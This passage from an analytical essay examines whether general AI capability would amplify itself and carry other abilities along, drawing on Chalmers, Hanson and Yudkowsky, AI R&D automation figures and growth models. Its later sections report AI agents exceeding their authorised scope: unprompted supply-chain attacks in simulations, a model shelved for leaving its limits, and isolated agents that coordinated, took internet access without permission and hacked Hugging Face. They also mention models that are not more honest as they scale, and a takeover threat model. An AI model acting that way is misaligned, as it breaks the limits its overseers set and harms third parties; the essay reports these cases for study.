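- It could calculate more accurately, but it can't do better than a perfect calculation.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
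- It could start with better initial probabilities, but without data it has no intelligent way to choose them.
- It could obtain better data, but for this it has to interact with the world.

Benthall concludes that a system can't improve its predictions very far just by rewriting its own code. Beyond some point it needs faster hardware and better data, which may become more expensive as the system improves.

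Benthall identifies real limits but doesn't show how far away they are. Exact Bayesian calculation is impractical for most interesting problems, and he notes that many widely used methods only approximate it, so algorithms may be able to improve a great deal before a system reaches those limits. His argument also applies most directly to a system that changes itself without outside help, but Chalmers's machines build successors, and they could buy hardware or run experiments to collect data. Benthall does establish that skill in designing algorithms may not be enough. If hardware or data were the main constraint, a measure of that skill alone could rise without a proportionate rise in G′.

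### Share of the work, speed of research and G′

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to AI research, which might seem to settle the matter. But such figures can measure three different things:

- the share of the research work that AI does;
- the speed of research, i.e. how much progress a team makes in a given time;
- G′, the capability of the best system that a given system could build.

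A large share need not bring a great increase in speed. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research becomes only ten times as fast. Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to show how one slow component can hold back an algorithm. If AI takes over 26% of the work in this way, research becomes only 1.35 times as fast. (This assumes that everyone does the same work as before, in the same order.)

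The meaning of a share also depends on what counts as AI doing the work. *When AI Builds AI* reports on an expert workshop that CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, hosted in July 2025. It notes that some people see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Experts also disagree about how likely automation is to bring a dramatic acceleration.

Greater speed does not necessarily bring a higher G′ either. Chalmers describes a speed explosion, in which each generation of machines runs twice as fast as the last. If the first generation takes two years to produce its successor, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. If each machine were also 10% more intelligent than its creator, intelligence would exceed any finite level in that time. But if the gains were 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on,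 intelligence would rise by only 21% over the same four years.

Yudkowsky's example of Fermi's reactor shows the reverse, because the same small k can produce very different rates of growth. The reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was this slow because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged with a delay. With the same k and no delay, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

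### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development is automated. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and applied Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude worked at AL4 in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It worked at AL3 or above in more than 90%, and at AL5 in none.

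The journalist Shirin Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. It clearly indicates that Claude does more of the work, if one trusts Anthropic's rating of its own product. But the index doesn't measure how long the work takes or how good the resulting models are, so it is at best indirect evidence about speed and provides little evidence about G′.

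OpenAI's figures are also self-reported. The company published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, this means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reproduces a chart in which every category of research activity has increased since the start of the year, but this increase doesn't show how fast the research is progressing. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly notes that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work the company hands to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), not how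 many researchers they could replace.

Some of Anthropic's other figures come closer to measuring speed. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. In the company's March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with access to the model Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

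A company may not work four times as fast even if its individual employees do. Anthropic reports that its staff now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and that they have far more ideas than they can pursue. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to greatly accelerate progress.

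A later and more independent estimate is higher than the one Anthropic published. According to the website Globaia, METR published an assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 and estimated that the pace of progress there had about doubled. METR based this partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its figure was higher mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. METR cautioned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

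This is the most direct evidence about speed, since it concerns how quickly the models themselves improve. But a doubling could have several causes. Todd warns that one apparent acceleration might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute, which developers could not sustain. Even if better AI researchers did cause the doubling, it would be a single change in pace. Strict tracking would require further increases in capability to keep bringing proportionate increases in what the systems can build.

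### Tests that compare one model with the next

Anthropic also compares its models by giving each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast.

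Running time has a natural zero and unit, so one can meaningfully say that Mythos Preview achieved about 17 times the speed-up of Opus 4. This makes the test better suited than a capability index to questions about proportion. But Anthropic notes that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and that nobody should expect real training to become 52 times as fast. The faster program also still trains the same small model. A developer could use the time saved to train a better one, but the test doesn't measure how much better it would be.

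Another experiment gave Claude more freedom. Anthropic asked a group of agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and the agents designed every experiment themselves. The problem is relevant whenever each machine in a series has to train a better successor. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap, while two human researchers closed about 23% in roughly a week.

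The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because the agents worked 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power, while the two researchers spent about 80 hours if they worked normal weeks. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The experiment shows that agents can do very well at a research problem with a definite score. Building a better general model is harder to score, and a method that works on small models may fail on large ones.

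Anthropic has also tested research judgement, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, as better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

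Anthropic chose moments at which the researcher had gone wrong, so these percentages do not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than its users. When the company repeated the test with 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, but with 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and the judge was itself a Claude model.

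### General capability or training for code

These results leave open which measure could serve as G. If AI research skill rises with general capability, a broad measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index might do the first job of G, at least approximately. If that skill rises because developers train their models specifically to write and test code, the appropriate G is narrower, perhaps close to the programming ability that Chalmers suggested.

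Anthropic's data fit the narrower explanation slightly better. Performance rose enormously on the training-code task, where a program can check the result, but only modestly on choosing a next step, where success is harder to define. Developers can most easily train models on tasks that a program can check. But the two trends are not really comparable, because a speed-up can rise from 3 to 52, while a percentage of better choices can't exceed 100. Newer models are also both more capable in general and better trained for code, and comparing successive models can't separate the two effects.

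It would be more useful to compare models that have the same score on a capability index but differ in how good they are at software. If they did equally well at AI research, that would be evidence that general capability is the cause, but if the models better at software did much better, that would be evidence for specific training. The published figures do not include this comparison.

Epoch AI's publications list, *Our latest work*, includes a result that counts against relying on the index. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard it expects of employees. A leading score therefore doesn't guarantee competent professional work. The index may still be informative, because the leading models may have done better than the rest, and Epoch AI's work consists largely of studying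 AI systems, not building them.

Good judgement may also affect the series differently from skill at running experiments. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so automating this work would bring compounding acceleration even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well. This is plausible as a claim about speed. But if small improvements eventually run out, how far the series can go will depend on rare ideas like the transformer, and a system that is excellent at routine experiments might have no higher G′ than a merely competent one. Anthropic acknowledges a similar possibility, that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher, and that progress might then stall until someone found a new architecture.

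To measure G′ directly, researchers would have to give AI systems of different capability the same computing power, data and time, and ask each to build the best successor it could without human direction. They would then measure the successors on the same scale as their builders. If more capable builders produced better successors, that would support a link between G and G′. Strict tracking would also require a builder with 10% more G to produce a successor with at least 10% more G, on a scale where such percentages are meaningful. Claude does not work at AL5 in any of Anthropic's research, so the present figures describe teams in which people still set the direction. They are evidence of what an AI company can build with better tools, but only indirect evidence of what an AI system could build alone.

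## Which other abilities would rise with it

Even if AI systems keep building successors that are better at building AI systems, the successors' other abilities may not improve. Chalmers's examples include science, philosophy, happiness, creating weapons, bringing about world peace and taking over the world. He leaves open how closely each would follow G, and says only that the connection seems more plausible at first sight for science than for happiness.

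Two items on the list, taking over the world and achieving world peace, depend on others as well as on the machine's own G. Suppose the odds in a conflict equal the ratio of the two sides' G, just as the odds in the Bradley–Terry model of chess equal the ratio of the players' strengths. A machine with 1,000 times the human level of G then has odds of 1,000 to 1 against people, but only even odds against a rival machine that has improved just as much. So no amount of G guarantees the capacity to take over the world unless one line of machines gets well ahead of the others. World peace requires several parties to agree, and even a brilliant negotiator may face someone who prefers to fight.

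### Building an ability instead of having it

Where the correlation with H is weak, Chalmers falls back on H′, the capacity to create systems with H. Chess supports him, because the engineers who built Deep Blue were far weaker players than their program. They needed to know something about chess and a good deal about search methods, but they didn't need to find its moves themselves.

Chess is a favourable case, however, because the results of games show which of two versions of a program is better, and a program can play as many games as its developers have computing time for. A designer who wants to raise some other H also needs a way to tell whether H has improved, and something for the new system to learn from.

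A simple model shows how much the first requirement matters. Suppose a designer builds 100 candidate systems whose true levels of H follow a bell curve, tests them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows how far the winner's H will be above the candidates' average, in standard deviations.

| Correlation between test scores and H | Expected gain with 100 candidates | Expected gain with 10,000 candidates |
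|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 | 3.85 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a designer's test correlates with H at only 0.2, producing a hundred times as many candidates helps less than keeping to 100 candidates and finding a test that correlates at 0.5. If the test has nothing to do with H, skill at producing candidates is useless. A machine with more G might devise better tests, but it eventually has to check them against H itself, which for medical skill means finding out whether patients recover.

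The second requirement is met just as unevenly across Chalmers's list. A system that is learning science can read millions of papers, but one that is learning to end wars has only a few recent wars to study and can't rerun any of them. If the benefits of a treatment take five years to appear, even a brilliant designer has to wait five years to see them. Designers can partly make up for this with simulations, or with systems that learn more from each example. Systems can probably get better at this, since people learn to speak from far less language than a language model needs.

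Happiness, Chalmers's example of the route through H′, meets neither requirement well. A developer can easily train a machine to report that it is happy, and the reports will improve whether or not the machine feels anything. A developer who can't measure happiness has no reliable way to increase it.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on insight and content

A central issue in the long dispute between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson was how far a better design can make up for missing knowledge. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from 2008 and the transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. The official subject was "foom", the possibility that a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's later description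 of the scenario, in which a small team finds one big innovation in the architecture of its AI software.

Architecture here means the way a mind learns and reasons, and content means what it knows, from the laws of physics to how to calm a crying baby. Hanson thought the key question was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights are about thinking in general, rather than about particular topics.

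Yudkowsky expected a few such insights to be enough. Like other defenders of general intelligence, he pointed to the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which he thought was mainly a difference in architecture. You can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs that say "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but you can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. He also pointed out that the world does not contain twenty species that each excel at a different aspect of intelligence. He thought the mind has some major systems that work together, much as the body has one heart rather than a hundred small ones. He also cited the g factor, but called it "pretty weak evidence".

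Hanson had another explanation for each of these observations. Abilities could correlate in people because one ability makes another more useful, because some chemical resource affects the whole brain, or because people with different talents marry and pass on both. None of these explanations requires clever people to have an architecture that others lack. He attributed human dominance over chimpanzees to culture, which brings little benefit until a species has enough of it and then lets discoveries accumulate. He said the rest of humanity would still outcompete a group of people who were given better brains and left in a forest, because it has much more to build on.

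Hanson's favourite historical case was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to improve the tools they worked with. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. It deliberately used its tools to make better tools, so it had something like a self-amplifying G, but it never became radically more productive, even at toolmaking. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. The case shows that a plausible feedback loop can be too weak to matter. It is weaker evidence about machines that can change how they think, and Yudkowsky insisted that this ability was the important difference.

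Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Cyc, a project to type common knowledge into a computer by hand. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had previously written Eurisko, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb but soon ran out of useful modifications. Lenat decided that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and Hanson found this plausible. Yudkowsky proposed testing a system by replacing every English word in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before, but he thought almost nothing in Cyc would survive. Hanson replied that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation. His objection to the test is fair, but it doesn't show that Cyc understood anything.

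### What each view predicts about breadth

Both men allowed that some AI systems could be narrow. Yudkowsky accepted that specialised methods could win at chess, but he doubted that a machine could match people at biology research unless it could also learn many other jobs. On this view, a machine that improves its own architecture becomes better at nearly everything. Hanson also expected superintelligent machines to be broad, but mainly because they would have vast content and computing power.

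Two invented formulas show what this means for the generality thesis. Let A be the quality of a machine's architecture and C its content in some field, with both starting at 1.

- If skill in the field is A × C, then a tenfold improvement in A makes the machine ten times as good in every field, even if it learns nothing new. A strictly tracks every H.
- If skill is whichever of A and C is smaller, then the same improvement achieves nothing until the machine acquires more content.

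Yudkowsky's view does not depend on the first formula, because a machine with a high A might quickly raise C by itself. Hanson, who doubted this scenario, described it as an AI that starts out knowing almost nothing and in a few weeks learns more than the rest of the world knows. Whether a machine could raise C quickly may depend on the field. It can quickly read every chemistry textbook, but it can't read what nobody has written down, such as how a particular factory's machines behave when they wear out.

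*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review on the forum LessWrong, compares both men's predictions in their debate with the first decade of deep learning. It favors Yudkowsky on Cyc, since modern AI systems don't use it. It favors Hanson on the importance of computing power and gives him a slight lead overall. It names no winner on the importance of human content.

Each side can cite an example. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero became better than any human at Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as confirmation of his view because the program needed only days to surpass what people had learned over centuries. Hanson considered it very slight evidence because he had always allowed that narrow tools could progress quickly without much content. Language models, which are much broader, learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The review notes that the paper on Google's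 PaLM 2 model credits more people with work on the data (18) than on the architecture.

The review is right that the agent for the video game StarCraft II needed human data to get started, but wrong to say the same of the Dota 2 agent. That agent learned by playing against itself, with some help from rules and rewards that its developers wrote by hand. So a program that can keep score can sometimes learn even a complicated game without human examples.

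Yudkowsky later claimed that, on Hanson's view, nothing like the language model GPT-3 should exist, because each field should have needed separate training. The review found no clear prediction of this kind by Yudkowsky in the debate, though he remembered making one. A commenter under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* still agrees with Yudkowsky, and thinks Hanson's admiration for Cyc shows that Hanson expected each skill to need its own engineering.

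Neither Yudkowsky's nor Hanson's view of breadth describes language models well on its own. One simple architecture works in many fields, as Yudkowsky would expect, but only after training on what people have written about them, as Hanson would expect. If a machine improved the architecture and stopped collecting content, the results would show which contributes more, but developers have so far improved both together.

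### Heylighen on bodies and surroundings

Some abilities may depend on things that no text contains. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who also commented on Chalmers's paper, doubts that intelligence is just information processing and fears that AI will lack a body through which to perceive and act. Chalmers replies, as he does to Nunn's worry about culture, that developers can build in what is missing, in this case by giving the AI a robotic body. They could also simulate a brain together with its body and environment, although this would take more resources than simulating the brain alone.

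This answers the claim that machines can't have bodies, but it doesn't show that their physical abilities would keep up with G. As in AI research, one slow component limits the gain. If half the time for a repair goes on handling tools, faster thinking can at most halve the total. Learning has the same problem, because a robot that learns by trying things has to wait for objects to fall, dry or break. Simulation avoids the wait only where it is accurate enough. In a rough estimate of how long brain emulation might take, Chalmers himself allows an extra century for embodiment and interaction with the environment.

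Heylighen adds that a lack of values, like a shortage of resources, might slow an explosion until it levels off. Chalmers replies that Heylighen's only reason is that values require a rich environment, which an AI could have. But the worry has some force for the route through H′. A designer needs a standard for judging whether one system is better than another, and a rich environment may not supply a standard for peace or wisdom that people would accept.

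### Mathematics, persuasion, forecasting and robotics

Recent results fit the idea that progress is fastest where a program can check the answer. The best score on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark was about 5% in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of these problems in September 2026. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

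As with skill in AI research, researchers cannot tell from these gains how much came from general capability and how much from special training. To separate the two, they have to vary the special training while keeping the underlying model the same.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) did this for persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They tested how well 19 language models could change the views of almost 77,000 people on political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The researchers concluded that such methods were likely to matter more than making models larger. The same methods also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Since one change can raise one H and lower another, this is a reason not to treat "communication" as one ability.

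A later preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. AI has therefore become strong at persuasion as well as mathematics. But the 2025 experiments suggest that a model's persuasiveness depends on how its developers trained it, and not just on its general capability.

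Forecasting may be closer to a by-product of general capability, since companies have had less reason to train for it than for code. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) compared models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. Newer models had been steadily closing the gap, and the institute extrapolated that they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

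Forecasts can be checked objectively against outcomes, but the check is slow because a model cannot learn from the outcome of a prediction about 2030 until 2030. Developers can instead use past events whose outcomes the model has not already seen, though this limits the number of questions. A machine with much more G might learn more from each question, but it could not make the answers arrive sooner.

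In robotics, general knowledge seems to help with some parts of a task much more than others. *π0.5* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes a model that controls robots as they tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. Performance improved as the company added training homes, and with about 100 it came close to that of a model trained in the test home. Leaving out web data mainly made the robot worse at identifying unfamiliar objects, while leaving out data from other robots and other homes made it worse at the chores. This roughly fits Hanson's emphasis on content, since the robot needed examples of handling objects to handle them well.

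### Dispositions

People also want machines to be honest, follow instructions and stay within the limits set for them. These are dispositions, meaning tendencies rather than abilities. A machine with a very high G could be honest or dishonest, so there is less reason to expect dispositions to rise with G than to expect skills to.

Some early measurements seemed to show that safety rises with general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) calculated a general capability score for dozens of language models and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Tests of truthfulness, for example, often ask about common misconceptions, so a model can score better simply by knowing more. The researchers use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. Some other measures,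 such as those of social bias, had little connection with capability. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models were less safe because they knew more.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a follow-up by Ren and colleagues, measured accuracy and honesty separately. It first asked models neutral questions to find out what they believed, then put them in situations that gave them a reason to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest about them. H therefore rose with capability in this experiment if it means accuracy, but not if it means honesty.

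Tests of how AI agents behave can mix the two up in the opposite direction, making greater skill look like a worse disposition. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports on a simulation in which models could, without being asked, attack targets outside their assignment by tampering with software the targets relied on. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference might reflect only greater skill. If both models had attempted the attack in 30% of runs, and the newer one had nearly always succeeded while the older one succeeded about one time in five, the figures would be almost the same.

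Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The report shows that a company can build a model at the frontier of capability that does not reliably respect such limits. It does not show that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessors, and one model can't establish a trend.

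The route through H′ is still open, because developers can train for a disposition directly, and OpenAI's tests at least detected the problem. But rare failures are hard to detect. If a model exceeds its authority in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. A company that then gives the model a million tasks a day should expect about a hundred failures daily.

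## What follows if the thesis holds only in part

The generality thesis may be only partly true if some abilities rise with G but developers have to train for others separately. Each of its two halves can be true or false independently of the other, so there are four cases.

| Does G amplify itself? | Does G bring other abilities with it? | What the argument still proves, absent defeaters |
|---|---|---|
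| Yes | Yes | There will be systems with G and H far above human levels |
| Yes | No | There will be systems with G far above human levels |
| No | Yes | Enough G would guarantee any level of H, but G may never get that high |
| No | No | Nothing |

### The four cases

If both halves are true, each generation of machines designs a better one and is also better than the last at chemistry, economics and negotiation. Developers don't have to plan for these skills. Even then, H may take hundreds of generations to rise much if it is only loosely correlated with G.

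If G only amplifies itself, we might get runaway programming skill with ordinary scientific judgement. After fifty generations, a machine could turn any precise specification into flawless software within seconds, and a bank could replace its old systems in an afternoon. But when researchers asked it which of five explanations of Alzheimer's disease deserved a ten-year trial, it would do about as well as a competent scientist does today, so medicine would gain better software but few better ideas. Such a narrow explosion could still do harm, because a superb programmer is probably also superb at finding the flaws in other people's programs.

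If raising G also raises other abilities but does not sustain further gains in G, a machine might match human experts at law, physics and AI research, but each generation of machines would improve on the last by less and less. G would then level off, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, and the other abilities would stop rising with it. People could still raise G by building more computers and finding better methods, but Good's reasoning gives no reason to expect them to do so quickly.

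*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an argument for rapid change that could hold even in this case. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast. Suppose that people do 100 units of research a year and AI systems do 1, and that the human figure grows by 4% a year while the AI figure grows tenfold. The total rises by 13% in the first year and 83% in the second, and in the third it becomes more than five times as large. The paper forecasts that a change of this kind would produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. More computing power and human ingenuity could sustain the trend for a while without machines designing machines. But the argument still requires AI systems to have broad abilities, because adding their labour to human labour makes sense only if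 they can do what human researchers do.

If neither half is true, AI might consist of separate tools, such as one that predicts the shapes of proteins and another that reads X-rays, each built by a human team with little help from earlier tools. The argument gives no grounds for predicting how such tools will develop. However, even if one candidate for G fails both tests, another may not, and two abilities that can't amplify themselves separately may be able to do so together.

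### Coding and judgement

A small model shows how. Let x be a machine's skill at coding and y its judgement about which designs and experiments are worth pursuing. Both start at 1, and the coding skill of the next machine is

next x = 1.2√(xy).

Suppose first that y stays at 1, perhaps because nobody knows how to train a machine for judgement. Then suppose that y follows the same rule as x.

| Generation | x if y stays at 1 | x if y follows the same rule |
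|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 6.19 |
| 26 | 1.44 | 114 |

With y fixed, coding improves by 20%, then 9.5%, then 4.7%, and levels off at 1.44, where 1.2√x equals x. Judgement is the bottleneck, since doubling y would double the ceiling to 2.88. Someone who measured only coding would see diminishing returns and might conclude that coding was near its limit. If human teachers improved the machines' judgement by 2% per generation, coding would eventually grow by 2% per generation too, staying about 38% ahead of judgement.

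If y follows the same rule, both abilities grow by 20% per generation and pass 100 in the twenty-sixth generation. This is what Chalmers means by joint self-amplification. The combined measure √(xy) amplifies itself, although neither ability does so alone, since either would stop at 1.44 if the other stayed fixed. The measure also rises in step with both abilities, so it fills both roles of G for these two abilities and this series of machines.

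If skill in medicine contributes nothing to designing the next machine, it falls outside the rule, and coding skill (x) and research judgement (y) can grow forever without affecting it. The rule for y is also the doubtful part of the example, because it requires good coders to be good at producing judgement. They can test a program in seconds, but may have to wait years to find out whether a research decision was wise.

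How much a bottleneck matters depends on how much the fixed ability contributes. Suppose judgement has a weight of w (0.5 in the original rule), so that the next x is 1.2 × x^(1−w) × y^w. If y stays at 1, the ceiling on coding is 1.2^(1/w).

| Weight of judgement (w) | Ceiling on coding |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.44 |
| 0.25 | 2.07 |
| 0.1 | 6.19 |
| 0.01 | About 83 million |

Programming skill could grow explosively while judgement stays ordinary, but only if judgement contributes very little to designing better programmers. More generally, a narrow explosion requires that the abilities that don't improve be almost irrelevant to building the next machine. If those abilities matter even moderately, the machines must either improve at them too or stop improving.

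### Efficiency and labour in place of intelligence

Some recent models use the amount of research labour instead of a measure of intelligence. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that machines have taken over all AI research and ask whether progress would then accelerate. Davidson and three colleagues then published *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Ord describes their model as one in which AI can already do research and development as well as people can, and what grows is its computational efficiency, or how much work it does with a given amount of computing power.

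Ord traces these models to an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

- A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ is at most 1. When it is below 1, twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.
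- β is greater than 0 and represents the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

If L stays constant, the percentage growth of A keeps falling, because β is positive. But when AI systems are the researchers, more efficient AI means more labour. If C is the available computing power, L = C × A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

If C is constant, growth accelerates when λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months and the third takes six. A becomes infinite in less than three and a half years. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. There is no explosion, but A still eventually passes every finite level. Chalmers's induction doesn't specify how long each step takes, so its conclusion about G could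 be true in both examples.

Nobody expects infinite efficiency, and Ord shows that the equation predicts it too readily because it treats feedback as continuous. In practice, each improvement has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help with the next. If this cycle has a minimum length, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period, and A stays finite however much each one adds. Ord thinks growth might speed up while the cycles get shorter, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once they can't, and finally level off.

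Ord also observes that a model of this kind describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, because at every stage the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and the best strategy presumably combines both. This is reasonable as a comparison between strategies, but it doesn't make the model's forecasts a minimum for what will happen, because the values of λ and β are uncertain and the equation omits some obstacles.

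Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, review the evidence on both. They report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research effort (λ/β in the equation). Any value above 1 means acceleration. If AI did all the research, returns stayed this high and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But they list obstacles that could prevent this, including the need for computing power to run experiments and the length of training runs, which can take three months or more.

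*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that if research is modelled as a single quantity of labour, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. In its model, efficiency alone can't remove the human bottleneck, and capability alone fails too, because a fixed supply of AI labour has to be spread over more and more tasks.

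The paper estimates from past trends that returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. Across a range of plausible inputs, both were above 1 in 49% of simulations, only capability in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. The paper warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, partly because published estimates of progress in efficiency differ by up to a factor of ten. These four outcomes also concern only the first half of the generality thesis.

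In models of this kind, then, G is efficiency, and it has to amplify itself. It doesn't have to make any single system better at medicine or diplomacy, because the models start by assuming that AI has all the abilities AI research requires. Using the models to predict progress in other fields does require breadth. If the systems can already do a chemist's work, a hundredfold gain in efficiency is like having a hundred times as many chemists, no more skilled than before and perhaps sharing one laboratory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accordingly predicts much faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics, where researchers have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. Ord adds that even unlimited computing power might not produce a system that excels at tasks where the quality of an answer is hard to check.

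### What arguments about risk require of G

Arguments that AI is dangerous differ in how broad they need the AI's abilities to be. Bostrom defines superintelligence as far ahead of people in virtually all domains. Such a machine would be better than us at almost anything we could do to stop it, so an argument about it doesn't have to identify the ability that would defeat us. But to show that a self-amplifying G would lead to such a machine, we have to show that G brings virtually every other ability with it, which is the most demanding version of the thesis.

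A narrower argument relies on only a few abilities, specified in advance, such as breaking into computers, deceiving people and running copies of oneself on stolen hardware. G then has to produce only those abilities. Chan and colleagues recount that in 2026 OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 of its agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and hacked into the company Hugging Face. The incident was not a catastrophe, but the agents needed skill at hacking and coordination to do this, rather than superiority in virtually all domains.

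Chan and colleagues think AI may become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. But whether a narrow explosion is safer than a broad one depends on which abilities come first. They give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. If AI improves at design but not at manufacturing, the lag between the spread of a virus and vaccination becomes more dangerous, and a broader G might reduce that lag.

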